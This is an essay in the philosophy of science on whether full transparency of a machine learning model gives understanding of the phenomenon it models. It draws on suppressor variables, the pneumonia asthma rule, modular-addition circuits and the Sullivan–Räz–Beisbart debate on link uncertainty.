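In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif follows Boge in distinguishing opacity about how a model operates from opacity about what it represents. The two often occur together, but an internally opaque model may still give predictions that people can make sense of, and learning more about a model's workings may not reveal how it relates to the world. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) discusses some philosophers' doubt that the parts of a deep network correspond to anything outside it clearly enough to support conclusions about the world.

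Suppose a radiologist had all three kinds of transparency for a COVID-19 network. She would know the learned algorithm, how the weights carry it out, and where every training image came from. If the network depended on a faint shadow that no textbook mentions, she would have a promising hypothesis about the disease. But she would still have to study patients to find out whether the virus causes the shadow.

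A surrogate model is one step further from the phenomenon than the network it imitates. Scientists have long used very simple models, such as the Lotka–Volterra equations for populations of predators and prey, to understand complicated phenomena. Páez points out that a short decision tree built to imitate a neural network is instead a model of the network. Its makers judge it by how closely it reproduces the network's outputs, including the mistaken ones. If the network diagnoses COVID-19 from a letter in the corner of the image, a faithful tree will do the same.

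## Can one understand a model fully and still be wrong about the phenomenon?

A model with two weights is a better test of this question than a large network, which nobody fully understands. Anyone who can multiply and add can follow the small model's whole computation. If they still reach a false conclusion about the world, the reason cannot be a lack of transparency.

### Two sensors and a heartbeat

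*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) criticised a common habit among brain researchers. They record brain activity with many sensors, train a classifier to tell two mental states apart, and assume that the sensors with the largest weights are the ones that pick up the relevant activity. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

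Their simplest example has two sensors. Sensor 1 records a signal s, such as the brain's response in an experiment, plus noise d, such as the patient's heartbeat. Sensor 2 records only the heartbeat, and s and d are independent:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second reading from the first:

x₁ − x₂ = (s + d) − d = s

This model has the weights (1, −1) and never makes an error. The two weights are equally large, although sensor 2 carries no signal. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the target by itself, but it improves the prediction by removing noise from another input.

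The weights show how to combine the sensors to extract the signal. The brain researcher wants to know something else, namely how strongly the signal appears in each sensor. Haufe and colleagues call this the activation pattern, and they prove that anyone can calculate it from the weights of a linear model with one more ingredient:

a = Σw / var(ŝ)

Here w stands for the weights, ŝ for the recovered signal and Σ for the sensors' covariance matrix, which shows how much each sensor varies and how much they vary together. Suppose s has variance 1 and the heartbeat d has variance 4. Then sensor 1 has variance 5, sensor 2 has variance 4, and their covariance is 4 because they share the heartbeat. Multiplying Σ by w gives 5 − 4 = 1 for sensor 1 and 4 − 4 = 0 for sensor 2, so the pattern is (1, 0), which is correct. The result doesn't depend on the variance of the heartbeat. If s has a variance other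 than 1, dividing by var(ŝ) still gives (1, 0).

Someone who looked only at the largest weights would still make the mistake. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the best classifier gives sensor 2 twice the weight of sensor 1, but sensor 2's readings have a correlation of only 0.04 with the two conditions. The correlation is 0.83 for sensor 1 and 0.92 for the weighted combination.

The same weights can also be right for a different phenomenon. If one sensor measures the water flowing into a tank, the other measures the water flowing out, and the two flows are independent, the best prediction of the change in water level is again x₁ − x₂, with weights (1, −1). But here both sensors measure something that affects the target. Someone who had studied only the weights could not tell whether the model described the tank or the brain. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable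 AI needs formalization*, make the same general point: weights that cancel noise in one dataset would combine separate pieces of information in another.

Researchers can distinguish the two cases using the covariance matrix, which describes the data rather than the model. For models fitted by ordinary least squares, the usual method for linear formulas, they can even get the pattern without the model's weights, by calculating how each sensor varies with the target.

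### Interpretability methods and the noise sensor

A researcher with a neural network would use an interpretability method instead of reading the weights. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated what many of these methods would report in a slightly more general version of the example. (XAI is short for explainable artificial intelligence.) The noise in the two sensors has a correlation of c and standard deviations of σ₁ and σ₂, and the best weights satisfy

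w₂ = −w₁ · c · σ₁/σ₂

In one setting, c is 0.8 and the variances are 0.8 and 0.5, so the sensor with no signal gets a slightly larger weight than the sensor with signal.

Most of the methods gave the noise sensor some importance. These included LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients (which adds up the model's sensitivity to an input along a path from a blank input to the real one), permutation importance (which shuffles one input and measures how much accuracy falls) and counterfactual explanations (the smallest change to the input that would reverse a decision). The activation pattern and a few others correctly gave it none.

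Two kinds of graph show where the difference comes from. A partial dependence plot sets sensor 2 to a fixed value, such as 3, in every recording, leaves sensor 1 unchanged and averages the output. In the heartbeat example, with s and d both averaging zero, the result is −3, so the output seems to depend on sensor 2. A marginal plot averages the output over only the recordings in which sensor 2 actually read 3. In those recordings sensor 1 also averages 3, because it picked up the same heartbeat, so the output averages zero. The partial dependence plot is misleading because it uses combinations of readings that rarely or never occur.

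Wilming and colleagues attribute the success of the better methods to their use of correlations in the data. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations still gave the noise sensor some importance.

LIME and permutation importance correctly show that the model's output depends on the reading from sensor 2. An engineer auditing the system needs to know this, because the predictions will fail if the sensor breaks. The mistake is to infer that the sensor carries the signal. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that even the phrase "using a feature" is unclear in such cases. If the patient's heart beats harder, both readings change and the output stays the same, but if someone alters only the reading from sensor 2, the output changes.

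They also give a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would use age to judge whether a patient's blood pressure was unusually high. A researcher who saw that age was important to the model might look for a reason why the disease affects old people, even though no such reason exists.

How often this happens in practice is uncertain. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the problem in simulations with many of the same methods, but describes its effect on real applications as hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields. Real suppressors are also rarely completely unrelated to the target.

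Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extend the correction to non-linear models in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. They start with a linear formula such as LIME's and adjust its weights using real data from similar cases. In a test with two informative inputs and one suppressor, LIME and two other methods gave the suppressor substantial importance, while the new method gave it almost none. The method needs representative data with enough cases near the one in question. They compare the inputs with the model's output rather than with the true answers, because using the true answers "would explain the task, not the model".

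Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using three sets of pictures. In the first set, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a faint watermark. In the second, half of each did, so the watermark carried no information. The third had no watermarks. The AUC of the networks trained on the first set fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was no longer informative, which shows that they relied on it.

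Five popular methods for highlighting important pixels nevertheless marked the watermark about equally strongly for all the networks, including those that had never seen one in training. Whether a test picture had a watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the importance given to that area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3 per cent. The methods' maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter.

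Someone misled by these saliency maps does not understand the model, so this result is not an example of understanding a model fully and still being wrong about the world. It does make saliency maps weaker evidence of shortcuts, but the researchers who studied COVID-19 networks did not rely on such maps alone.

### The asthma rule

Converting weights into patterns removes inputs unrelated to the target, but it would not have helped in the best-known medical case, where the misleading input was related to the target.

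In the mid-1990s, an American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for the simpler logistic regression. Another program in the project, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

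The rule described the data correctly. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher than average. The project team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew how to correct the asthma problem, but could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned.

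Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that was both accurate and readable. They trained it on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients, of whom about 11 per cent had died. For each patient, it adds up separate contributions to the risk:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The constant β₀ sets the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that depends on one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ depends on a pair of inputs. The model had 46 single terms and 10 pairs, and a doctor could look at a graph of every one. Its AUC of 0.857 was slightly better than that of any less readable model it was compared with on this dataset. However, the model also treated asthma as lowering a patient's risk.

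A doctor who has studied all 56 graphs knows how the model reaches every prediction, but she would be wrong to conclude that asthma protects people against pneumonia or that she can safely send a patient with asthma home. The model estimates how likely a patient is to die given the care that such patients usually received, and she needs to know the risk without that care. In a slide presentation, Caruana (2022) says the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. The asthma term is correct for insurers because they want to know what will happen under normal care.

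Defenders of readable models can reply that reading the model exposed the problem, which is an important advantage. The neural networks had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it in them. Reading the new model also turned up two suspicious terms that the original project had missed. These terms lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The graph for heart rate led Caruana and colleagues to discover that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered every normal value as zero.

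But nothing in the model could have shown that intensive care was the reason, because none of its 46 inputs recorded what treatment a patient received. People who knew how the hospitals worked supplied that explanation. For lung disease and chest pain, Caruana and colleagues only suspect that patients received earlier or more aggressive care, and they recommend further investigation.

Reading a model's terms is also most likely to reveal an error when a term is surprising. Doctors questioned the asthma term because they already knew that asthma is dangerous for people with pneumonia. The cancer term raised the predicted risk, as they would expect, and Caruana and colleagues offered several plausible reasons for it. A term with the expected direction for the wrong reason could easily escape notice.

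### One sum, two algorithms

Both the sensor model and the pneumonia model leave out something about how the world produced the data. Even if a model's learned function matched the phenomenon exactly, it would still be a mistake to assume that the phenomenon produces its results the way the model does.

Addition modulo n is a convenient test, because mathematicians already know everything about the function. It means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by n. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 7 = 3. As McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) took apart small networks that had learned this task. They described a method that later became known as the Clock:

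1. Place each number on a circle, so that a becomes the point (cos ka, sin ka) and b becomes (cos kb, sin kb). Here k = 2πf/n, and the whole number f, the frequency, sets the spacing between neighbouring numbers.
2. Add the two angles by multiplying coordinates, using identities such as cos(ka + kb) = cos ka · cos kb − sin ka · sin kb.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

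The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

Zhong and colleagues described a second method in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). The Pizza starts with the same points on a circle but takes their average, which lies inside the circle. This needs no multiplication of the inputs. The network then doubles the angle of the average point. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the resulting score for each answer:

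|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on the difference between a and b, which has nothing to do with their sum. When the two points are almost opposite each other on the circle, their average is near the centre, all the scores are close to zero, and the network relies on its other frequencies.

The two methods give the same answers. Suppose a researcher trained a network on sums done by a mechanical calculator and found that it used the Pizza method, which averages points on a circle. She would know exactly how the network adds, but she would be wrong to conclude that the calculator adds the same way.

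In 2025, McCracken and colleagues argued that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one more abstract algorithm rather than two different methods, much as two programs can carry out the same search procedure with different data structures. They relate the algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, units of each frequency respond to a different group of possible answers that includes the correct one, so the correct answer gets the highest score when the network adds up their contributions.

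Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the original trained networks and examined whole groups of units together. In the supposed Clock network, these units formed the same flat disc as in the Pizza network, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variation. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". This conclusion depends on assumptions about how the units are arranged, which they tested across hundreds of circuits. They also found that when a network receives the two numbers side by side, instead of combined, it forms a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions. They regard the disc as a flattened version of this surface.

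Given these findings, the modular addition networks are no longer good evidence that ordinary training produces unrelated algorithms for the same task. The mathematical point still holds, since the Clock and the Pizza are both correct ways to add. The calculator might use either, though it more likely uses a different method.

### Several explanations of one network

Comparing a network's mechanism with one in the world also requires knowing which mechanism the network has. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability identify a single explanation. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

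Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies. In the first, they looked for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the same outputs as the whole, and then worked out what its units do. Many circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several consistent interpretations. In the second, they began with a possible algorithm and looked for units that correspond to its intermediate steps. They tested the match by changing a step in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network. More than one algorithm matched perfectly, and the same algorithm could fit in several places in the network.

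Some of this ambiguity comes from weak tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A program copies its input, 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Removing B shows that A is enough to reproduce the output, and removing A shows the same for B. Choosing the smallest circuit does not resolve the ambiguity, since the two circuits are equally small.

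Changing one part at a time helps tell the explanations apart. If the input is 1 and a researcher sets A to 0, the real program still outputs 1 because B is intact. The explanation that mentions only A wrongly predicts 0. The explanation that mentions only B fails in the same way when she sets B to 0. Only the explanation with both parts passes every test.

Larger models may be less ambiguous in some situations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of units in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer, but less so when it was confident.

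Méloux and colleagues question whether explanations have to be unique. For some purposes, an explanation may only need to predict what the network will do or help someone control it. An engineer repairing a network can reasonably accept that standard, but a scientist who wants to use the network's mechanism as a hypothesis about nature has a harder problem, because two incompatible explanations would suggest different hypotheses.

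### The argument and a reply

The case against sufficiency has three premises:

1. To understand a phenomenon, a person needs a largely correct account of what depends on what in it.
2. Someone who fully understands how a model computes knows its learned function and the steps that carry it out.
3. The same function, computed in the same steps, can be the best predictor of phenomena in which different things depend on each other.

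Someone can therefore know everything about the computation without knowing which of these phenomena she is dealing with. The brain sensors, the water tank and the pneumonia model all support the third premise. In the pneumonia case, a hospital where asthma really protected patients could produce the same data, and therefore the same model, as one where intensive care protected them.

A critic could reject the second premise. Someone who does not know why sensor 2 has a weight of −1 knows how the model computes but not why it succeeds, and the critic may reasonably say that full understanding of a model includes both. But to know why the model succeeds, that person has to know that both sensors pick up the heartbeat, and the doctor has to know about intensive care. Full understanding of the model then brings some understanding of the phenomenon only because the critic's definition already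 includes it.

Scientists do not have to rely on one model. The statistician Leo Breiman argued in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In his example, there are 142,506 ways to choose 5 inputs out of 30, and many of the resulting formulas may have nearly the same error. This is a good reason to distrust an explanation taken from a single model. But a feature shared by all the good models is less likely to be an accident of one training run and more likely to reflect the phenomenon.

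Adding a third sensor that also records only the heartbeat shows what this reply gets right and what it misses. The weights (1, −1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −½, −½) all recover the signal perfectly. A researcher who saw only the first model might think that sensor 3 was useless. Comparing all the perfect linear models would correct her, because they share only a weight of 1 on sensor 1 and weights on the other two that add up to −1. She could correctly conclude that sensor 1 is indispensable and that she needs at least one of the others to remove the noise. These are facts about the recordings as well as the models. But if she thought that a large weight meant that a sensor carried the signal, comparing models would not correct her, since every perfect model gives weight to at least one sensor that doesn't record the signal.

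The modular addition networks give the reply some support. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies used grew roughly with the logarithm of n in several types of network, and proved that about this many are enough to separate the correct answer from the others. So what the networks had in common reflected something about the arithmetic. But they also had similar units, and their training discouraged large weights, so some of what they shared may have come from these choices. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding of the numbers used about n/2 frequencies.

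The asthma pattern also appeared in all three readable models: the rules, the logistic regression and the later additive model. This agreement was good evidence that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often in these hospitals, but all the models had learned from patients who received the usual care. Withholding intensive care from randomly chosen patients with asthma would separate the effect of asthma from the effect of treatment, but no hospital could ethically do this.

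## Can an opaque model give understanding of the phenomenon?

A doctor can read every term of the pneumonia model and still misunderstand asthma, so a transparent model is not enough for understanding the phenomenon. Whether it is necessary is another matter. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), argues that it is not, and that scientists can learn about the world from networks they cannot follow. Her argument has three premises:

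1. A person can use a model to understand a phenomenon without knowing how the model carries out its function, as long as she knows what it does at a high level.
2. Scientists know what a deep network does at a high level, because they know how they trained and tested it and can examine it with methods such as saliency maps.
3. Equally opaque networks give different amounts of understanding, depending on how much evidence connects each one to the phenomenon.

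Sullivan concludes that when a network fails to give understanding, the reason is usually link uncertainty rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is her term for a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

### Factorials and checkerboards

Sullivan's simplest example is the factorial. The factorial of a whole number n, written n!, is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, so 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. A recursive program uses the rule n! = n × (n − 1)!. It expands 4! to 4 × 3!, then to 4 × (3 × 2!), and so on down to 1, before it multiplies anything. An iterative program multiplies as it counts up and stores only the running product, which for 4! is 1, then 2, 6 and 24. An engineer who wants to check the calculation halfway through should choose the iterative program. But a climate scientist whose model needs factorials can explain a weather pattern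 without knowing which program it uses.

Her second example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Coins of two types, representing two groups of people, occupy a checkerboard. A coin stays where it is if at least 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own type, and otherwise moves to the nearest free square. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays if at least three match. Once the coins stop moving, the board is segregated, even though the rule allows every coin to have mostly neighbours of the other type.

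Programmers have written many versions of Schelling's model of segregation. People can learn from it that mild preferences for similar neighbors could produce segregation without any discrimination by institutions, even if they don't know the programming language or follow any single simulated resident's moves. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. Explaining why an actual city is segregated also takes evidence that such preferences determine where its people move. Researchers tested this only years later and found limited support. Until then, Sullivan says, the model could not explain real segregation, although people understood how it worked.

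Sullivan does not think that every black box can give understanding of the phenomenon. Someone who knew only that Schelling's program turns scattered dots into clustered ones could not use it to explain anything. Justin (2024), in *Deep Learning in Science*, illustrates acceptable ignorance with a beginner who programs the model himself but does not know how to check whether 30 per cent of the neighbours match, so he downloads a function that does it. He can still plausibly claim to understand the model as a whole, because he knows what the function does.

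According to the second premise, scientists who use deep networks are in the beginner's position. They choose the number of layers, the form of the units and the procedure for adjusting the weights, and they test the trained network on new cases, but they cannot say why training produced particular weights. A saliency map may still show, for example, that a network distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Sullivan thinks scientists learn enough about the network from such checks for it to help them understand the phenomenon.

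A comparison of three networks supports the third premise. Deep Patient learned from the records of about 700,000 hospital patients to predict 78 diseases, and improved predictive accuracy by 15 per cent. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly. Doctors often test for that disease at routine check-ups, so the poor result suggested that the network partly tracked their decisions to order tests. Its link to the causes of disease is therefore incomplete. The link is stronger for the melanoma classifier, since dermatologists already knew how the appearance of a mole relates to cancer. It is weakest for the network that inferred sexual orientation from photographs, which partly tracked the conventions of dating profiles. Sullivan considers the three networks equally opaque, so she attributes the differences in the understanding they provide to the strength of the link.

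This comparison shows that the link matters, but not that opacity is harmless. If three plants in the same dark room get different amounts of water, the differences in their growth show that water matters, but not that the plants have enough light. In a 2022 reply to Sullivan, the philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart likewise accept that scientists need evidence for the link but deny that this makes understanding the network unnecessary.

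### A function that nobody can state

Räz and Beisbart first attack the comparison with factorials. Anyone who knows what a factorial is has a short rule that gives the right output for every input. They contrast this with the recognition of handwritten digits, a standard exercise in machine learning. The usual dataset has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 pixels high and 28 wide. If every pixel is either black or white, the number of possible images is

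2^(28 × 28) = 2^784 ≈ 10^236

The correct classifier would assign the right digit to every image that shows one. People know its outputs for the labelled images, but they have no short rule for the rest and could never label them all. No one has a short rule for the function the network has learned either, and researchers sometimes cannot predict how its output will change when they alter an image slightly.

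Räz and Beisbart are right that the analogy between a factorial program and a neural network is weak. A program that correctly computes factorials has to give 24 for 4, whereas a network only approximates the correct classifier, and nobody knows in advance where it will go wrong. Sullivan could reply that scientists know the network's task is to recognise digits, but that task does not determine what this network will do with a smudged 7.

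Schelling's model is a poor comparison for a deep network for a similar reason. Schelling chose simple rules under which people move when they are clearly in the minority, so a sociologist can think through what would happen if people became more tolerant. A deep network's rules come from training and involve too many parameters for anyone to reason with them this way.

Saliency maps do not fill the gap. In its basic form, a saliency map gives each pixel i of an image x the value

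Sᵢ(x) = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

which is the rate at which the network's score f changes when the pixel becomes slightly brighter. This describes the network's behaviour only very close to one image. Suppose the score rises with a pixel's brightness until the brightness reaches 0.5, and then stays at its maximum. At a brightness of 0.8, the rate of change is zero and the map marks the pixel as unimportant, although blacking it out would lower the score. Because the network is not linear, a map for one image may also say little about another that looks very similar.

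Some saliency methods are unreliable even for the single image they are meant to explain. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests, one that replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and one that trains a network on randomly assigned labels. A map that shows what the network has learned should change in both cases, but some widely used methods failed the tests.

*Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* defends methods that explain a network with a surrogate. Critics complain that a surrogate works quite differently from the network and only rationalises its outputs. The paper replies that scientific models also simplify and misrepresent what they describe, and scientists learn from them anyway. This is a good answer to that complaint, but it does not justify a method that fails Adebayo's tests, because even a simplified model should reflect changes in what it describes.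 The ideal gas law, for example, ignores the size of molecules, but the pressure it predicts still changes with the temperature.

Räz and Beisbart accept that saliency maps can expose a fault, as they did with COVID-19 networks, but deny that a map that looks fine shows the network is fine. The denial matters more for Sullivan's second premise, because she needs the maps to show that a network is suitable, not only that some are unsuitable.

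### Success for the wrong reasons

Räz and Beisbart's main argument concerns generalisation, a network's ability to do well on cases outside its training data. Some networks correctly classify more than 99 per cent of new handwritten digits. Researchers do not fully know why networks generalise so well, and an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2017) shows why this is puzzling.

Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks still learned to give each training image its shuffled label, which they could do only by memorising. Networks of the same kind, trained on the correct labels, do well on new images, so they must have learned more than a list of training labels. Something makes them find a pattern when there is one, even though they could memorise the whole training set.

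Classical statistical theory tries to guarantee good performance with inequalities of this form:

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + penalty

The penalty is larger for more flexible models and smaller for larger training sets. Suppose a network is trained on images with shuffled labels from ten equally common classes. It makes no errors on the training images but gets 90 per cent of new cases wrong, so the penalty must be at least 0.9. If the penalty depends only on the type of network and the training images, it is the same when the labels are correct. The theory's upper limit on the error is then at least 90 per cent, even if the network trained on correct labels is wrong only 1 per cent of the time.

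Räz and Beisbart conclude from this that if nobody knows why a network succeeds, it may be using features that accompany the right answer without explaining it, as the pneumonia models did with asthma. Such a network can predict a phenomenon accurately without providing a how-actually explanation, which gives the real causes rather than possible ones.

Some researchers hope that better theory will help. If mathematicians could prove that a network does well even in the worst case, the network would probably not depend much on misleading correlations. This may be too optimistic, because such guarantees usually assume that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. A pneumonia model could satisfy the guarantee for hospitals that keep treating patients the same way and still mislead a doctor about asthma.

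Theory has advanced since Zhang's experiment, though Berner and colleagues reported in 2021 that understanding of generalisation had improved mostly in simplified cases such as linear models. *How neural networks represent data* (Conner-Simons, 2025) describes the Canonical Representation Hypothesis, a proposal from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that a network's internal representations and weights become aligned with each other during training.

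Imbue's *Learning mechanics*, an interview about a research programme for a general theory of deep learning, treats learning as the movement of a network's parameters. The work it draws on includes exact solutions for deep linear networks, which have many layers but can compute only linear functions, and a 2025 theory of how two-layer networks learn features. These results explain parts of the training process, but they do not identify the features that a particular weather or X-ray network depends on.

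She may not need a general theory for that. Räz and Beisbart acknowledge that someone could find out why one network performs well without knowing why networks in general do. She would still have improved her understanding of the phenomenon by learning more about the network, which is enough for their argument against Sullivan.

### Evidence for the link depends on the model

Sullivan could reply that if a network relies on misleading features, its connection to the phenomenon is poor, which she already counts as link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart answer that finding out which features a network uses, and how it combines them, is a way of understanding the network. They conclude that understanding a model and reducing link uncertainty cannot be cleanly separated. Reducing link uncertainty usually means learning about the model, and someone with background knowledge of the phenomenon can reduce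 it by understanding the model better.

Dermatologists know that an irregular border is a warning sign of melanoma. That knowledge links the melanoma classifier to the disease only if the classifier responds to the border. If it responded instead to a ruler that a doctor had placed next to the mole, what dermatologists know about borders would be irrelevant. Sullivan's favourite example of a strong link therefore depends on an assumption about how the classifier works.

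Some evidence for a link does not depend on such knowledge. Tests at new hospitals exposed the faulty COVID-19 networks without it, and Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, treat such unexpected failures in real use as a general problem. But a successful test shows only that the predictions hold for the patients tested. Beisbart later clarified that there may be strong evidence that a network tracks correlations in the world but no reason to think that it contains an explanation of them. In that case, link uncertainty is low in one sense, but the scientist is no closer to knowing why the phenomenon occurs.

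### What the model is supposed to help explain

The philosophers Elay Shech and Michael Tamir think that Sullivan's two main concepts are each too broad. *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for ignoring details of a model. The colour of the ink on a subway map never matters to a traveller, and the choice between two factorial programs is irrelevant in the same way. The connections between the stations do matter, because they make the map useful. Much of what a network learns is like the connections, and although a scientist can sometimes ignore it too, she needs a reason that depends on the context. For instance, if several interpretability methods all pick out the same features as important, she has less need to know exactly how the network computes its estimates.

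They also distinguish two kinds of link uncertainty. A link can fail empirically, because no evidence connects the model to the phenomenon, or representationally, because the data or the model misrepresent the phenomenon. Sullivan's own example of a representational failure is the pneumonia model, whose asthma pattern was real but no guide to treatment.

Sullivan, in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, welcomes the division of link uncertainty but rejects the distinction between kinds of irrelevance. She argues that no detail is irrelevant in itself, because relevance depends on what someone wants to understand. A model's programming language makes no difference to someone studying segregation, but it matters to an engineer who wants to know why the program crashes. Whether something counts as a task or as implementation can also change. Working out which stations are connected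 is a task, but it is also part of how a program carries out the larger task of drawing the map.

The deeper disagreement is about the target of understanding. Shech and Tamir propose that people use a machine learning model to understand "the relationship(s) of features represented by the data". They consider it inappropriate to expect the model also to explain why a feature is predictive. Sullivan calls this view model-centric, and holds that scientists use the relationships in the data to understand the world. She thinks a model can lead scientists to an explanation, which they then support with evidence from elsewhere, without being an explanation itself.

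Shech and Tamir's target lies between the network and the phenomenon, so calling their proposal "model-centric" is not quite fair. Deep Patient's records, for example, may contain a relationship between how often doctors order a test and who later receives a diagnosis. That relationship exists whether or not anyone trains a network on the records, so learning about it is not just learning about a model, but it doesn't explain how people become ill. The question is whether scientists should be content with understanding this kind of target. According to Khalifa, Lawler and Shech's introduction to *Scientific Understanding and Representation*, Shech and Tamir replied to Sullivan that people should moderate their expectations of such models, and added that the risk of drawing false conclusions from a model is not unique to machine learning.

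In her reply, Sullivan also moves some way towards her critics. She says that the importance of a model's features becomes relevant when scientists try to reduce link uncertainty, and that the question is which aspects of the model they need to know in each case. This is weaker than the claim that understanding phenomena does not require transparency. She still holds that most of the work is outside the model, in checking it against other models and against the world.

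### A forecast rewritten as an argument

Much of this dispute depends on what "understanding" means. Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, observes that most philosophers writing on the subject have asked about one use of AI, as a tool that helps an individual explain why something happens. Beisbart examines an especially simple case, in which a scientist trains a network, runs it once and obtains a prediction, such as that a thunderstorm will hit a city in the afternoon. She knows how to train the network and interpret its output, but not what it does with the input. If the prediction is right, does she understand why the storm occurred?

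Beisbart's requirements for explanatory understanding amount to five conditions, modelled on the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief:

- **Explanation:** she has an argument that leads to the storm and contains something explanatory, such as a law of nature, a cause, a mechanism or a pattern of reasoning that also accounts for many other things. It contains no irrelevant information.
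- **Correctness:** the explanation is true, or at least fits the important observations.
- **Acceptance:** she believes the explanation or accepts it in some similar way.
- **Abilities:** she can use it to draw conclusions.
- **Justification:** she has good reasons for accepting it.

The network itself supplies no argument in words, so Beisbart reconstructs one. Here X stands for the quantities in the input, Y for those in the output and f for the learned function:

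(i) At time t₀, the quantities X have the values x.

(d) At the later time t, the quantities Y depend on the values of X at t₀ as f specifies.

(r) Therefore, at time t, the quantities Y have the values f(x).

Premise (i) comes from the input, and d stands for "deep neural network". The conclusion (r) includes the storm, or at least the pattern of numbers from which the scientist infers it.

### Testing the five conditions on a thunderstorm

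Suppose the forecast came from one of the networks by Weyn and colleagues, which learned to predict the weather with almost no meteorological knowledge. If the argument explains the storm, premise (d) must provide most of the explanation. But f is not a law any physicist would recognise, and the premise does not name a cause or describe a mechanism. Unlike the equations in a conventional simulation, it also doesn't unify different phenomena, since we have no reason to expect f to predict anything except the weather.

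Premise (d) might still be a compressed form of several assumptions about the atmosphere, one of which is a law. Beisbart says that a network contains an explanation if a proper account of what it does would include such assumptions. He does not rule this out for weather networks, but he says the scientist cannot tell, because she would have to describe what the network does in terms of air and water instead of units and weights.

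Premise (d) could be very difficult to break down. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) asks whether, and in what sense, such models represent their targets, and notes that philosophers disagree about what representation requires. The premise also leaves open what happens inside the network, since different networks can compute the same function, as the Clock and the Pizza showed. Braun (2025) points out that this is true even of deep linear networks. A scientist who wants to match an intermediate step to something in the atmosphere therefore has to examine her particular network.

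In one successful case, researchers recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on planetary orbits, but they had built other parts of Newton's mechanics into the network. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

The forecast also includes values for the whole globe, most of which are irrelevant to a storm over one city. Philosophers have excluded irrelevant premises from explanations since Henry Kyburg's example of salt under a spell. All salt under the spell dissolves in water, but the spell does not explain why it dissolves. Beisbart treats irrelevant information in the forecast as a lesser problem, because some networks directly output a label such as "thunderstorm".

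The evidence for correctness is the network's record, so if it has forecast many storms successfully, the scientist has some reason to believe premise (d). Strictly speaking, one wrong forecast would make the premise false, and every weather network gets some forecasts wrong. Beisbart sets this problem aside, partly because a statistical explanation does not have to get every case right. More seriously, a good record supports the forecasts better than it supports any explanation behind them. For example, the weather networks that lack the butterfly effect still forecast well.

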